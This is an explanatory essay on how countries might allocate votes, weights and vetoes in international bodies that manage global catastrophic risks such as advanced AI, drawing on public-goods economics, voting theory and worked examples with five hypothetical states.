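# How countries should share votes and vetoes over global catastrophic risks, including advanced AI

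## Why does a shared danger leave countries with a voting problem?

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill people or ruin their lives across much of the world at once. Pandemics and nuclear war are the standard examples, and many researchers and governments now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Countries that want to manage such a danger together must first settle which of them vote, how many votes each gets, how many votes a proposal needs to pass, and whether any single country can block it.

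Existing organisations allocate votes and vetoes in very different ways. Each member of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in economic distress, gives larger economies more votes. On the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. According to Forethought's informal research note *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), roughly 45% of international organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the legal scholars Posner and Sykes found every major system controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attributed this more to the unsolved problem of designing a rule that lets the group decide efficiently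 while protecting each member's legitimate interests than to great-power politics.

### Free riding, weakest links and free driving

Voting matters only if countries need to decide together. One reason they do is that safety from a global danger is a public good, meaning that one country's safety leaves no less for others and no country can be excluded from it. Each country therefore has an incentive to let others provide it, which economists call free riding. Within a country, the government overcomes this with taxes and laws. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can do the same to states, so the supply of global public goods depends on what states volunteer.

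How serious this problem is depends on how much each country gains relative to the cost. If an all-or-nothing measure costs 10 and one country gains 12 from it, that country will probably pay and the rest will benefit for free. Barrett puts the polio vaccine in this class, with the United States as the country that gained enough to pay. If five countries instead gain 4 each, the measure is worth 20 to the group, but no country will pay for it alone, so they have to coordinate.

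Coordination can be hard even when the return is enormous. The smallpox eradication programme nearly failed, although by the estimates Barrett uses, it took about $100 million of international assistance and has saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. About a third of that assistance came from contributions that the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), voted to make obligatory. The rest was voluntary, and Barrett calls that giving miserly.

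Climate change creates the same incentive, but as a matter of degree. The harm depends on total emissions, so each country weighs the cost of its own cuts against its own small share of the benefit and stops cutting too early. Cuts in one group of countries can also push polluting industry into others. For AI, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that states, companies and laboratories may all underinvest in safety because each can benefit from what the others spend. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar problem among companies, where one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the losses.

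Other kinds of protection are only as good as the weakest country's contribution, so a generous country cannot make up for a negligent one. Disease eradication is the clearest case, because a virus that survives in one country is not eradicated. Similarly, if doctors in one country misuse an antibiotic, resistant bacteria can spread to countries where doctors prescribed it carefully. Emissions cuts do add up across countries, since a tonne saved in one place makes up for a tonne emitted in another. The closest climate example is a moratorium on artificially cooling the planet, which a single defector could end.

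AI safety also depends partly on the weakest link. As of November 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A company that guards its own model well therefore protects the world only for a limited time if a comparable model soon circulates without the same safeguards. Shared standards and incident reporting may help, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), their effect depends on who takes part and whether they cover the actors and activities that create the hazard.

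Free driving is close to the opposite of free riding. Weitzman (2015) developed the idea in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* for solar geoengineering, the injection of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. He cites a cost of roughly $8 billion a year, which any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. Countries would disagree about how much cooling they want. Suppose five of them prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If there is no rule and no easy way to undo what another country has done, the fifth country goes ahead and everyone lives with 10, the highest level that any of them wants.

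A country that tolerates reckless experiments on dangerous pathogens imposes a risk on others in much the same way, since an outbreak need not stop at its border. With AI, the risk comes from a state or company that trains a system it cannot control. In a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists who met in Venice in 2024 warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Weitzman's model fits AI imperfectly, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is expensive and so only a few actors could be the driver. But the same logic applies to an expensive activity if an actor expects to come out ahead by acting alone, and a developer that anticipates large profits or a military advantage may well expect that.

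Free riding and free driving cause different disagreements among countries. When the problem is free riding, members broadly want more of the same thing but disagree about who should pay for it. When the problem is free driving, they disagree about how much of the activity there should be at all, so some countries will not get the level they want. Restraint is then a weakest-link good, because a limit on dangerous AI training fails if one capable developer ignores it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), all nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety research and information, even with those they regard as competitors. Accepting a binding limit is a larger commitment than sharing research, since it can require a country to stop something it wants to do.

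### Consent comes before voting

A national parliament can bind citizens who voted for the losing side, but international law works mostly by consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, but it creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Even an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

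That last exception makes international voting possible. States can consent in advance to losing some votes by signing a treaty that lets a majority bind the minority. They can also consent by silence. Regulations that the World Health Assembly adopts bind every WHO member that does not explicitly reject them. Barrett notes that participation is voluntary under either arrangement, and that it may commit a state to little. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the WHO's health regulations already bound China, but they required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so Chinese authorities did not break them by keeping the outbreak secret. WHO members have since revised the regulations.

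In *Against Consent*, the legal scholar Guzman (2012) argues that international law relies too heavily on consent. He gives the example of a state whose pollution harms its neighbour. Tighter controls would help the neighbour more than they would burden the polluter, but the polluter refuses them because it would bear the burden while the neighbour would get most of the benefit. Requiring consent blocks changes that do more harm than good, but it also blocks every change that helps most states a great deal and hurts one slightly.

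States can sometimes be bound without their consent. Guzman lists customary law, a small set of norms from which no state may depart, the Security Council and the European Union, and he considers all but the European Union too weak to solve the problem. Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) examined competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. It found that the law remained largely consensual, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal and unilateral measures, often with a pronounced hierarchy among states. Weak formal voting rules therefore do not necessarily leave weak states freer, because powerful states may make decisions outside the formal system.

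Countries may also join an agreement and then fail to comply with it. Many developing countries accepted an agreement on intellectual property because membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) depended on it, and Guzman reports that compliance has been a major issue ever since. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models this difficulty. In the model, nobody can force a sovereign country to follow a collective decision, so the voting rule has to be self-enforcing, meaning that outvoted members must find it in their own long-run interest to comply. Members may instead withdraw, subject to legal limits that no police force enforces. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may leave as the treaty's own terms allow or with the agreement of all the others. If the treaty has no terms on leaving and the others do not all agree, a party may leave only if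 the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice.

### What a vote counts and what it leaves out

A country's *preference* is the option it favours. Of Guzman's two states, the victim favours tighter pollution controls and the polluter opposes them. A country's *stake* is the amount it gains if the decision goes its way and loses if it does not. Suppose the victim's stake is 10 and the polluter's is 4.

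*Voting weight* is the number of votes a country may cast, and the *threshold* is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. If each state has one vote and the threshold is more than half, the controls get one vote out of two and fail. The *default* is whatever happens if no proposal passes, which in this case means that pollution continues. The polluter gains 4 and the victim loses 10, so together they are 6 worse off than they would have been with the controls.

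If the stakes are swapped, so that the polluter has 10 at stake and the victim has 4, the vote is still one to one and pollution still continues, but this is now the better result for the pair. Equal votes give the same result in both cases because they record which side each country is on, but not how much it cares or stands to lose.

The victim might pay the polluter to accept the controls. In the original case, the controls would turn the victim's loss of 10 into a gain of 10, an improvement of 20, and leave the polluter 8 worse off. Any payment between 8 and 20 would therefore leave both states better off than the default. Guzman accepts that such deals work in principle but stresses that they get harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement in the 1940s. By 2012 the WTO had 153 members, and the round of talks it had opened in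 2001 had still produced no result.

Each of the two states also holds a *veto*, the power to block a proposal alone. Some vetoes are written into the rules, as on the Security Council. Others result from a high voting threshold, as at the IMF, where amendments need 85% of the votes and the United States is the only member that can block them alone, as Forethought notes. A veto's value depends on what happens if no proposal passes. Where no rule exists, states may generally do as they like, so a polluter can keep polluting unless its victim persuades it to stop. Likewise, a country that wants to train AI systems without limits can do so for as long as no limits exist.

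*Consensus* means adopting a proposal without a vote when no member formally objects, whereas unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. Under consensus, a country that mildly dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, but one that objects can still hold up all the others.

### Five states vote on AI training

Two countries can only agree or tie, so the example here is a hypothetical body of five states, which can decide by majority and whose members differ in the ways that matter for AI.

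| State | Position | Average stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leading AI developer | 6 | 1 |
| B | Second AI developer | 5 | 1 |
| C | Chip supplier | 2 | 1 |
| D | Populous, no frontier developers | 4 | 1 |
| E | Small | 2 | 1 |

The five states vote repeatedly on binding limits on AI training, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use. A state gains its stake when the decision goes its way and loses it otherwise. The stakes are assumed averages over many votes, and adding them together presumes that a unit of loss means the same in a rich state as in a poor one. For simplicity, each state is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, whatever the others do, although real developers might oppose limits more often than not.

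Suppose that C, D and E want a limit and A and B oppose it. If each country has one vote, the limit passes three to two. The winners gain 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 and the losers lose 6 + 5 = 11, so the five together are 3 worse off than if the issue had never come up, and 6 worse off than if the limit had failed. The total would be the same if the developers, A and B, feared an accident and asked for a limit, and C, D and E voted it down.

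Equal votes rarely go wrong in this example. The five states can divide in 16 ways, ignoring which side votes yes and which votes no, and in 14 of them the side with more votes also has more at stake. The other failure occurs when A and D, whose stakes total 10, lose to B, C and E, whose stakes total 9. Votes in proportion to average stakes would reverse both results, although whether a larger stake entitles a country to more votes is a separate question.

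A and B do the frontier training, so in practice a limit that C, D and E impose on them works only if they comply. Either may leave if it expects to do better outside. It would then train whatever it likes, and the other four would bear the risk without a vote on it. C could threaten to withhold chips, but D and E have no comparable threat.

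## What counts as a country's stake, and does a larger stake justify more votes?

If votes had been proportional to stakes, A and B could have defeated the limit that C, D and E passed. Whether the two developers deserve extra votes is a moral question that can't be answered from the totals. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey argue that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it.

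### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not just money. Strong feelings alone don't justify extra votes. Equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it, and people with no stake get no vote. Governments already follow this pattern when they leave a town's affairs to its residents. If democracy meant equal power for everyone, all the world's citizens would vote on every important decision.

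One argument for giving more votes to those with larger stakes starts from equal respect, which is also the usual argument for equal votes. On this view, equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a great deal to lose. A second argument, from autonomy, holds that a person should decide alone on what concerns only her, so when a decision concerns several people, those it concerns most should have the most influence. Both arguments are about persons, so they apply to countries only if a country's stake is the sum of its residents' stakes, which rules out counting a government's prestige or its hold on office.

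They also use a theorem to argue from results. Let I(x) be how well off a voter is under option x, and let f be a function that rises more slowly as people become better off, so that a gain to someone badly off counts for more. When the choice is between x and y, the voter's weight is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, measured by f, and likewise for y. The option with more votes is therefore the one with the higher total of f(I).

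Suppose f is the logarithm of income and a decision would cost two people $1,000 a year each. One earns $10,000 a year and the other $50,000. Their weights are about 0.105 and 0.020, so the poorer person gets roughly five times as many votes for the same loss.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the weights, so its practical value depends on whether anyone can supply them. That requires comparing interests across people and setting new weights for every pair of options. The theorem also assumes that people vote in their own interests. An international body can hardly recalculate its votes for each proposal, so it faces the separate problem of choosing fixed weights that do well on average. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that can measure stakes may still need to vote, because it is often possible to know roughly how much a decision matters to people without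 knowing which option they favour.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, accept proportional weights but reject the extra priority for the badly off. They imagine two equally well-off people, one of whom has far more at stake in a decision, and claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey must give them equal votes. This does not follow from the theorem, which gives a person whom the decision barely affects a weight near zero. Their stronger objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and whoever chooses f settles part of that disagreement before anyone votes. This would be a serious obstacle among countries, since a strongly curved f moves votes from rich countries to poor ones.

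### Who should have a say at all

Proportionality requires a list of the people who have stakes. The best-known rule for drawing it up is the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024) summarise in *The All-Affected Principle*: if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. A standard example is an islander whose home may disappear because of emissions from industrial countries, and who has no formal say over those countries' policies.

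The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circle in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That gives virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. He considers narrowing the rule to people who would probably be affected, but this still leaves a very large electorate. His fallback is a limited world government that hears appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international law could oblige states to compensate them.

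In *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, Koenig-Archibugi (2016) argues that the principle is less demanding in practice because earlier decisions restrict later ones. Creating a body to limit AI training would affect nearly everyone, so nearly everyone has a claim to a say in its design. Once a treaty has fixed the limit, the inspection schedule for one data centre affects far fewer people. He adds that a say over the schedule does not make up for exclusion from the design.

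Some theorists would include only those who are subject to a set of rules. Koenig-Archibugi points out that if being subject means having a legal duty to obey, this leaves out people whom a state coerces without expecting them to follow its laws. The criterion also fits global catastrophes badly, because the residents of E have no duty to obey A's laws but could die in an accident at A's laboratory. The breadth of the all-affected principle is not a problem here, because a decision that could end in human extinction affects everyone. The disagreement is about how much weight each should have.

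Angell and Huseby illustrate why the weight of a vote matters with three people and three proposals. Each person strongly favors a different proposal, which the other two mildly oppose. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one. If each vote is weighted by the person's stake in that proposal, all three pass, and everyone gets the result that matters most to them.

Goodin and Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Angell and Huseby object that a French voter would then get less say than a Swedish voter over Australian rules that affect both equally, because the French voter already influences a nuclear power.

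### Equal states or equal people?

Two older ideas of equality compete with proportionality. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and one vote per state expresses that idea. Under this rule, nobody needs to measure anything, and small states keep some protection against large ones. But if one state has a thousand times the population of another, each resident of the smaller state has in effect a thousand times the say.

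The argument from autonomy supports sovereignty over matters that stay within a country's borders, but not a right to endanger people elsewhere. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and think some kind of world government is needed because so many issues have worldwide consequences.

Treating people as equals suggests giving more populous countries more votes, though not necessarily in strict proportion. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) asked which weights give every individual the same influence on a collective decision when countries vote through delegates. If people's preferences are independent of one another and follow the same distribution everywhere, votes should be proportional to the square root of population, so a country with 100 times as many people gets 10 times the votes. If opinion divides along national lines, the weights quickly become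 proportional to population itself, and the larger country gets 100 times the votes. Limits on AI could well divide opinion this way, because whole countries gain or lose from having an AI developer.

Many people picture global democracy as a second UN chamber with seats allocated by population. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that critics dismiss this as wildly unrealistic, but also that broad voting rights within countries came later than limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding the sovereign to account. By that precedent, states might make AI developers answerable for cross-border harm long before agreeing on how to share votes.

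### Five measures, five rankings

Governments that accepted proportionality would still have to agree on how to measure a stake. The table gives invented figures for the five states, as percentages of the group's total. D is populous and poorly protected against accidents, and C contributes mainly by supplying chips. Responsibility means a state's share of the risky training. The last column shows the result if votes are allocated by each measure and C, D and E propose a limit that A and B oppose.

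| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 | 25 | 3 | 50 | 2 | Passes, 55 to 45 |
| Exposure to harm | 14 | 18 | 5 | 55 | 8 | Passes, 68 to 32 |
| Expected economic gain | 45 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 2 | Fails, 25 to 75 |
| Contribution | 35 | 20 | 30 | 12 | 3 | Fails, 45 to 55 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Fails, 5 to 95 |

So the choice of measure can decide the vote, and it is obvious which measure each country would prefer. But some measures estimate a country's stake better than others. The stake is the difference between the country's economic gain and its exposure to harm. Suppose unlimited training brings A an economic gain of 14 and an expected harm of 8, while D gains 3 and expects a harm of 7. A then has a stake of 6 in favour of unlimited training, and D has a stake of 4 against it. Votes by gain alone would give A almost five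 times as many votes as D. A country that could both gain and lose a great deal may have only a small stake in the decision, because the two nearly cancel.

Contribution is a good measure for shareholders, who hold votes in proportion to their shares and can lose what they put in. But when a country pays for inspectors, its residents' lives are also at risk, and so are the lives of people whose governments paid nothing. There may be good reasons to give contributors votes, such as keeping them in the body, but these are bargaining reasons. Responsibility for the danger is an even weaker claim to power. A country that caused a danger may be obliged to pay for protection or accept limits, but votes in proportion to responsibility would let A and B approve whatever they liked.

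Population is a reasonable starting point because it counts the people who have stakes, but using it assumes that the average stake is the same in every country. That assumption is plainly false for most decisions. It looks most plausible for extinction, since everyone would lose the rest of their life. Each country's loss of life would then be proportional to its population, with some adjustment for age because younger people would lose more years. But if the same deaths are valued in money, the stakes are very unequal between countries.

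### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has built a model that helps to separate what people have at stake from how they feel about risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow much faster but might kill everyone. A person who consumes c gets utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū is added so that being alive is worth more than that. γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

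Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. For the average American he puts it at about 6, or roughly $250,000 against consumption of $40,000. With γ = 2 and US consumption set to 1, v(c) = 7c − 1. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American therefore values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, or $50,000. If votes were proportional to stakes measured in dollars, that person would get about a fifth of the American's votes for losing the same year of life. This is a strong reason to count lives rather than their dollar value when allocating votes, and to keep dollar values for decisions about spending.

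In Jones's model, a society runs the AI as long as the extra growth is worth the danger. If growth is 10% a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is 10. Jones says he made up the 1%.

With logarithmic utility, the society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4%, and with γ = 3 it should accept a total risk of only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, Americans should not start under any of these three utility functions.

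Jones observes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Under his formula, with γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, a country at half of US consumption should accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for the United States. At a yearly risk of 2%, the United States should refuse the gamble, while the poorer country should still accept a total risk of about 10%. Two governments could therefore agree on all the facts about the danger and still vote on opposite sides.

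This assumes that growth reaches the poorer country as fast as the richer one. If the profits stay with A and B, D bears the risk without the gains and should be more cautious than they are. Longer lives also raise the acceptable risk. In a second version of the model, with γ = 2, the acceptable one-off risk rises from about 5% to 29% if successful AI also halves ordinary death rates.

A poor country's greater need for growth is part of its stake, because growth does more to improve its residents' lives. If two countries differ only in their willingness to gamble, their stakes are equal. That difference should affect how they vote, not how many votes they get, because extra votes for the bolder or the more anxious country would reward strength of feeling. Jones's γ measures both how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer and how reluctant people are to gamble, so a government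 cannot use the model to tell which of the two explains its preference.

### What self-interest already justifies

A country may protect the world for selfish reasons, without being offered votes to do so. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that the US government could fund a set of protections against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters for less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these protections would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which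 about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

The least well-supported number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which rests on the judgement that the protections would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. The conclusion also depends on the country's size. A country with a tenth of the US population and the same value per life would gain about $65 billion, so it would not pay $400 billion alone. Even the United States would turn down a programme that cost $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk, although a coalition could share the cost and gain more than it spent.

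Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main case, the risk from AI is 1% over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, a society that cares only about people now alive should spend 15.8% of its output each year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

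Both calculations are about paying for protection, not giving up profitable AI training. Large rich countries may therefore fund safety research without any vote, but countries still need to decide together on binding limits and on programmes too expensive for any one of them.

### People who do not exist yet

Future people have a great deal at stake in whether humanity survives, but they cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for those who cannot represent themselves, chosen as the people most likely to take proper account of their interests. For future generations, they favour making the whole electorate the trustee. This would change little among countries, since multiplying every country's votes by the same factor leaves their relative weights unchanged. Future people would benefit only if present voters chose to consider them.

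A separate trustee with its own votes would have the opposite problem. If future people greatly outnumber the living and their stakes count in full, strict proportionality would give the trustee nearly all the votes. People also disagree about whether those who will never exist if humanity dies out have a stake in preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject the view that the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, and argue that democratic voters would not tolerate the sacrifices that view could require. They propose that governments count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of the future. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think could build extensive refuges for surviving a catastrophe.

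In Jones's 2025 model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. But giving the future more weight does not always favour caution. In Jones's earlier model, if γ is 2 and AI would bring unlimited consumption at once, it lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%. If AI would also halve death rates, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. Two honest trustees for future generations could therefore vote in opposite ways if they disagreed about whether AI would lengthen lives.

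### Unrepresentative governments and inflated claims

Votes allocated by stake would go to governments, which may not represent the people who hold that stake. Koenig-Archibugi found a gap of this kind in a child labour project run by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, with the Indian government and donors. The global approach behind such projects includes penalties for employers, but the roughly 60 parents he spoke to in four villages assisted by the project gave priority to schools where teachers turned up and did not discriminate by caste or poverty. Four villages cannot represent India, but they show how a country can take part in a decision while the people most affected want something else.

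One response is to reduce the votes of unrepresentative governments, but someone would have to grade them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn against grading individual voters because measuring competence is highly controversial and publicly judging someone incompetent is harmful in itself. Their warning seems to apply to governments too. Reducing a dictatorship's votes would also leave its population with no representative at all. Still, giving such a government extra votes on behalf of its people is hard to defend, so the case for weighting votes by population is weaker where people cannot remove their rulers.

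If a larger stake brought more votes, every government would also have a reason to exaggerate its own. A body can avoid relying on governments' claims by fixing weights in advance from public statistics such as population. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, a voter choosing between two options has nothing to gain by voting insincerely. But the weights would be less accurate, because public statistics miss much of what makes a particular decision important to a particular country.

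Basing votes on published figures can also change what countries do. If votes depended on economic gain from AI or the amount of training within a country's borders, a government could win votes by building more data centres, and the body would be rewarding the activity it was meant to restrain. Governments would find it much harder to inflate their population.

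## How should votes be weighted when stakes differ?

An international body needs fixed voting weights, but the weights in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem change with every proposal. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) identifies the fixed weights that give the highest total expected benefit. If each country's representative can vote only yes or no, these weights are proportional to the countries' expected stakes.

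### Why votes should match expected stakes

Suppose a country votes yes, and let G be the total amount its residents can then expect to gain if the proposal passes. If the country votes no instead, let L be the total amount they can expect to lose if it passes. Once every country has voted, the best estimate of what the proposal is worth to everyone is

(sum of G over the countries voting yes) − (sum of L over the countries voting no).

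The body should pass the proposal if this estimate is positive and reject it if it is negative. This gives the best expected result for every combination of votes, so no other rule based on the same votes can do better on average. If each country's G equals its L, the rule is a weighted majority in which each country has G votes and a proposal needs more than half of the total. If every country loses more from an unwanted change than it gains from a wanted one, and the ratio is the same for all of them, the threshold rises but the weights stay the same.

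Barberà and Jackson assume that preferences are independent across countries. If they aren't, one country's vote could be evidence of how much another has at stake. For example, if A opposes only the strictest limits on AI training, then A's opposition suggests that D, which wants a limit, has more to gain than usual. The best rule would then have to respond to the whole pattern of votes, so adding up fixed weights would not be enough. But if each country's stake stays the same from vote to vote, stake-based weights maximise the total benefit however countries' preferences are correlated. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) traces this result to work by Rae and Taylor in 1969 and Fleurbaey in 2008.

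Weighting votes by stakes also assumes that countries vote for what they want. This is fairly safe for a single vote between two options, but less safe when governments trade votes across issues or accept aid in return for support. It also assumes that governments want roughly what their residents want. If a government's votes are unrelated to its residents' interests, by Barberà and Jackson's logic its weight should be zero however many people it rules, because its votes are no evidence of what would benefit them.

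With three or more options, fixed weights can also produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's changing weights avoid such cycles.

If stronger preferences counted for more, governments would exaggerate theirs. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) considers rules that can take intensity into account, assuming that voters cannot pay each other and that their preferences are independent. Among rules that give nobody a reason to lie, the one with the highest total benefit is again a weighted majority, with weights equal to each voter's expected gains, regardless of how strongly the voter feels about the current proposal.

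### Votes and power in the five-state body

The five states' average stakes are 6, 5, 2, 4 and 2, so those are their efficient voting weights. The weights total 19, and a proposal needs 10 votes to pass.

A state's voting weight does not show how often its vote decides the outcome. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union but could never change a result. The Banzhaf measure of a member's voting power is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which its own vote decides the outcome. These deciding combinations are called swings.

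State D has 4 votes, so it decides the outcome when the yes votes of the other four states add up to between 6 and 9. Those four can vote in 16 ways, and D decides the outcome in six of them: when the yes votes come from A alone, A and C, A and E, B and C, B and E, or B, C and E. D's voting power is therefore 6/16, or 37.5%. These six cases are D's swings. The five states have 26 swings in total, so D's share of power is 6/26, or 23%.

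| State | Votes | Swings | Share of votes | Share of power | Average benefit with one vote each | Average benefit with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 32% | 38% | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 26% | 23% | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 11% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 21% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 11% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total | 19 | 26 | | | 7.125 | 7.625 |

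B has more votes than D but no more power. Weights of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, with 5 votes needed out of 9, would give the same result in every possible vote. Different weights can produce the same rule, so small errors in estimating stakes often make no difference. For example, the states would have got the same rule if they had put B's stake at 4 instead of 5.

Each state's benefit in the table is its stake multiplied by its voting power, which is the chance that its vote is decisive. A state always gets its way when its vote is decisive. Otherwise, it is as likely to lose as to win, so its gains and losses cancel out on average. A therefore gains an average of 6 × 10/16 = 3.75 per vote. With one vote each, a state is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases.

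Weighting the votes raises the total from 7.125 to 7.625, but only A benefits. A gains 1.5, C and E lose 0.5 each, and B and D neither gain nor lose. So although the weights are efficient, C and E would be better off rejecting them, and B and D have no reason to prefer either system. A could compensate C and E and still gain, but the voting rule doesn't require it to.

### What equal votes cost

*The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) defines this price as the proportion of the total benefit lost by using equal votes. Here it is 0.5 out of 7.625, or 6.6%. If voters are equally likely to favour each option and their preferences are independent, the price rises as stakes become more unequal. If A had all 19 units of stake, equal votes would still yield 7.125, while letting A decide alone would yield 19.

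The loss from equal votes is smaller when countries mostly agree. If each of the five states independently favours 90% of proposals, close votes are rare and the loss is less than half of one percent. An organisation that mainly passes uncontroversial technical standards therefore loses little by giving each member one vote. Binding limits on AI training are likely to be more divisive, with more unequal stakes.

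A treaty that has to treat all votes alike can sometimes do better than a simple count of yes and no votes. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, proved that this is possible with three or more voters but not with two. In their example, two voters almost always either gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while the third gains or loses 1. The best rule that counts only yes and no votes is unanimity, which is worth about 2.6 on average. A rule under which voters report how much they stand to gain or lose can raise this to nearly 5, because it lets the two high-stake voters pass a reform over the third's mild objection.

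Governments seem very unlikely to accept this rule. It has to pass the reform even when all three voters report that they would lose 100, because otherwise the third voter would have an incentive to exaggerate. It also works only if everyone knows the exact probabilities of each gain and loss, and Azrieli and colleagues note that no such rule works if honesty has to be each voter's best choice whatever the others do. In practice, a body that wants to account for unequal stakes in a single yes-or-no vote will have to give its members unequal votes.

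### Square roots or population?

A government normally casts all its country's votes for one side, even if nearly half of its residents disagree. The benefit of following its vote therefore depends on how many more residents support that side than the other. If 62% favour a proposal, 38% oppose it, and all care equally, this surplus is 24% of the population. Barberà and Jackson show that a country's efficient weight is this surplus averaged over many votes.

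In their simplest example, two countries have one resident each and a third has three. Everyone has the same stake and is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of everyone else. If votes were proportional to population, the third country would decide everything. But its residents all agree only a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so its majority outnumbers its minority by 1.5 people on average. Weighting each country by this average margin gives weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, so any two countries can outvote the third, just as if each had one vote. On average, the people who get their way outnumber those who don't by 1.75 under this rule and by 1.5 under population weights.

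In large countries whose residents form their opinions independently, the average surplus grows with the square root of population. The geneticist Lionel Penrose arrived at the same square root in 1946 by asking how to give every person equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel explain his reasoning in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012). A voter in a country of n voters tips the result only if the others are evenly split, which for large n happens with probability of about √(2/(πn)). That is roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. Since a voter in the larger country has half the chance of tipping the national result, the larger country needs twice the voting power, even though it has four times as many voters.

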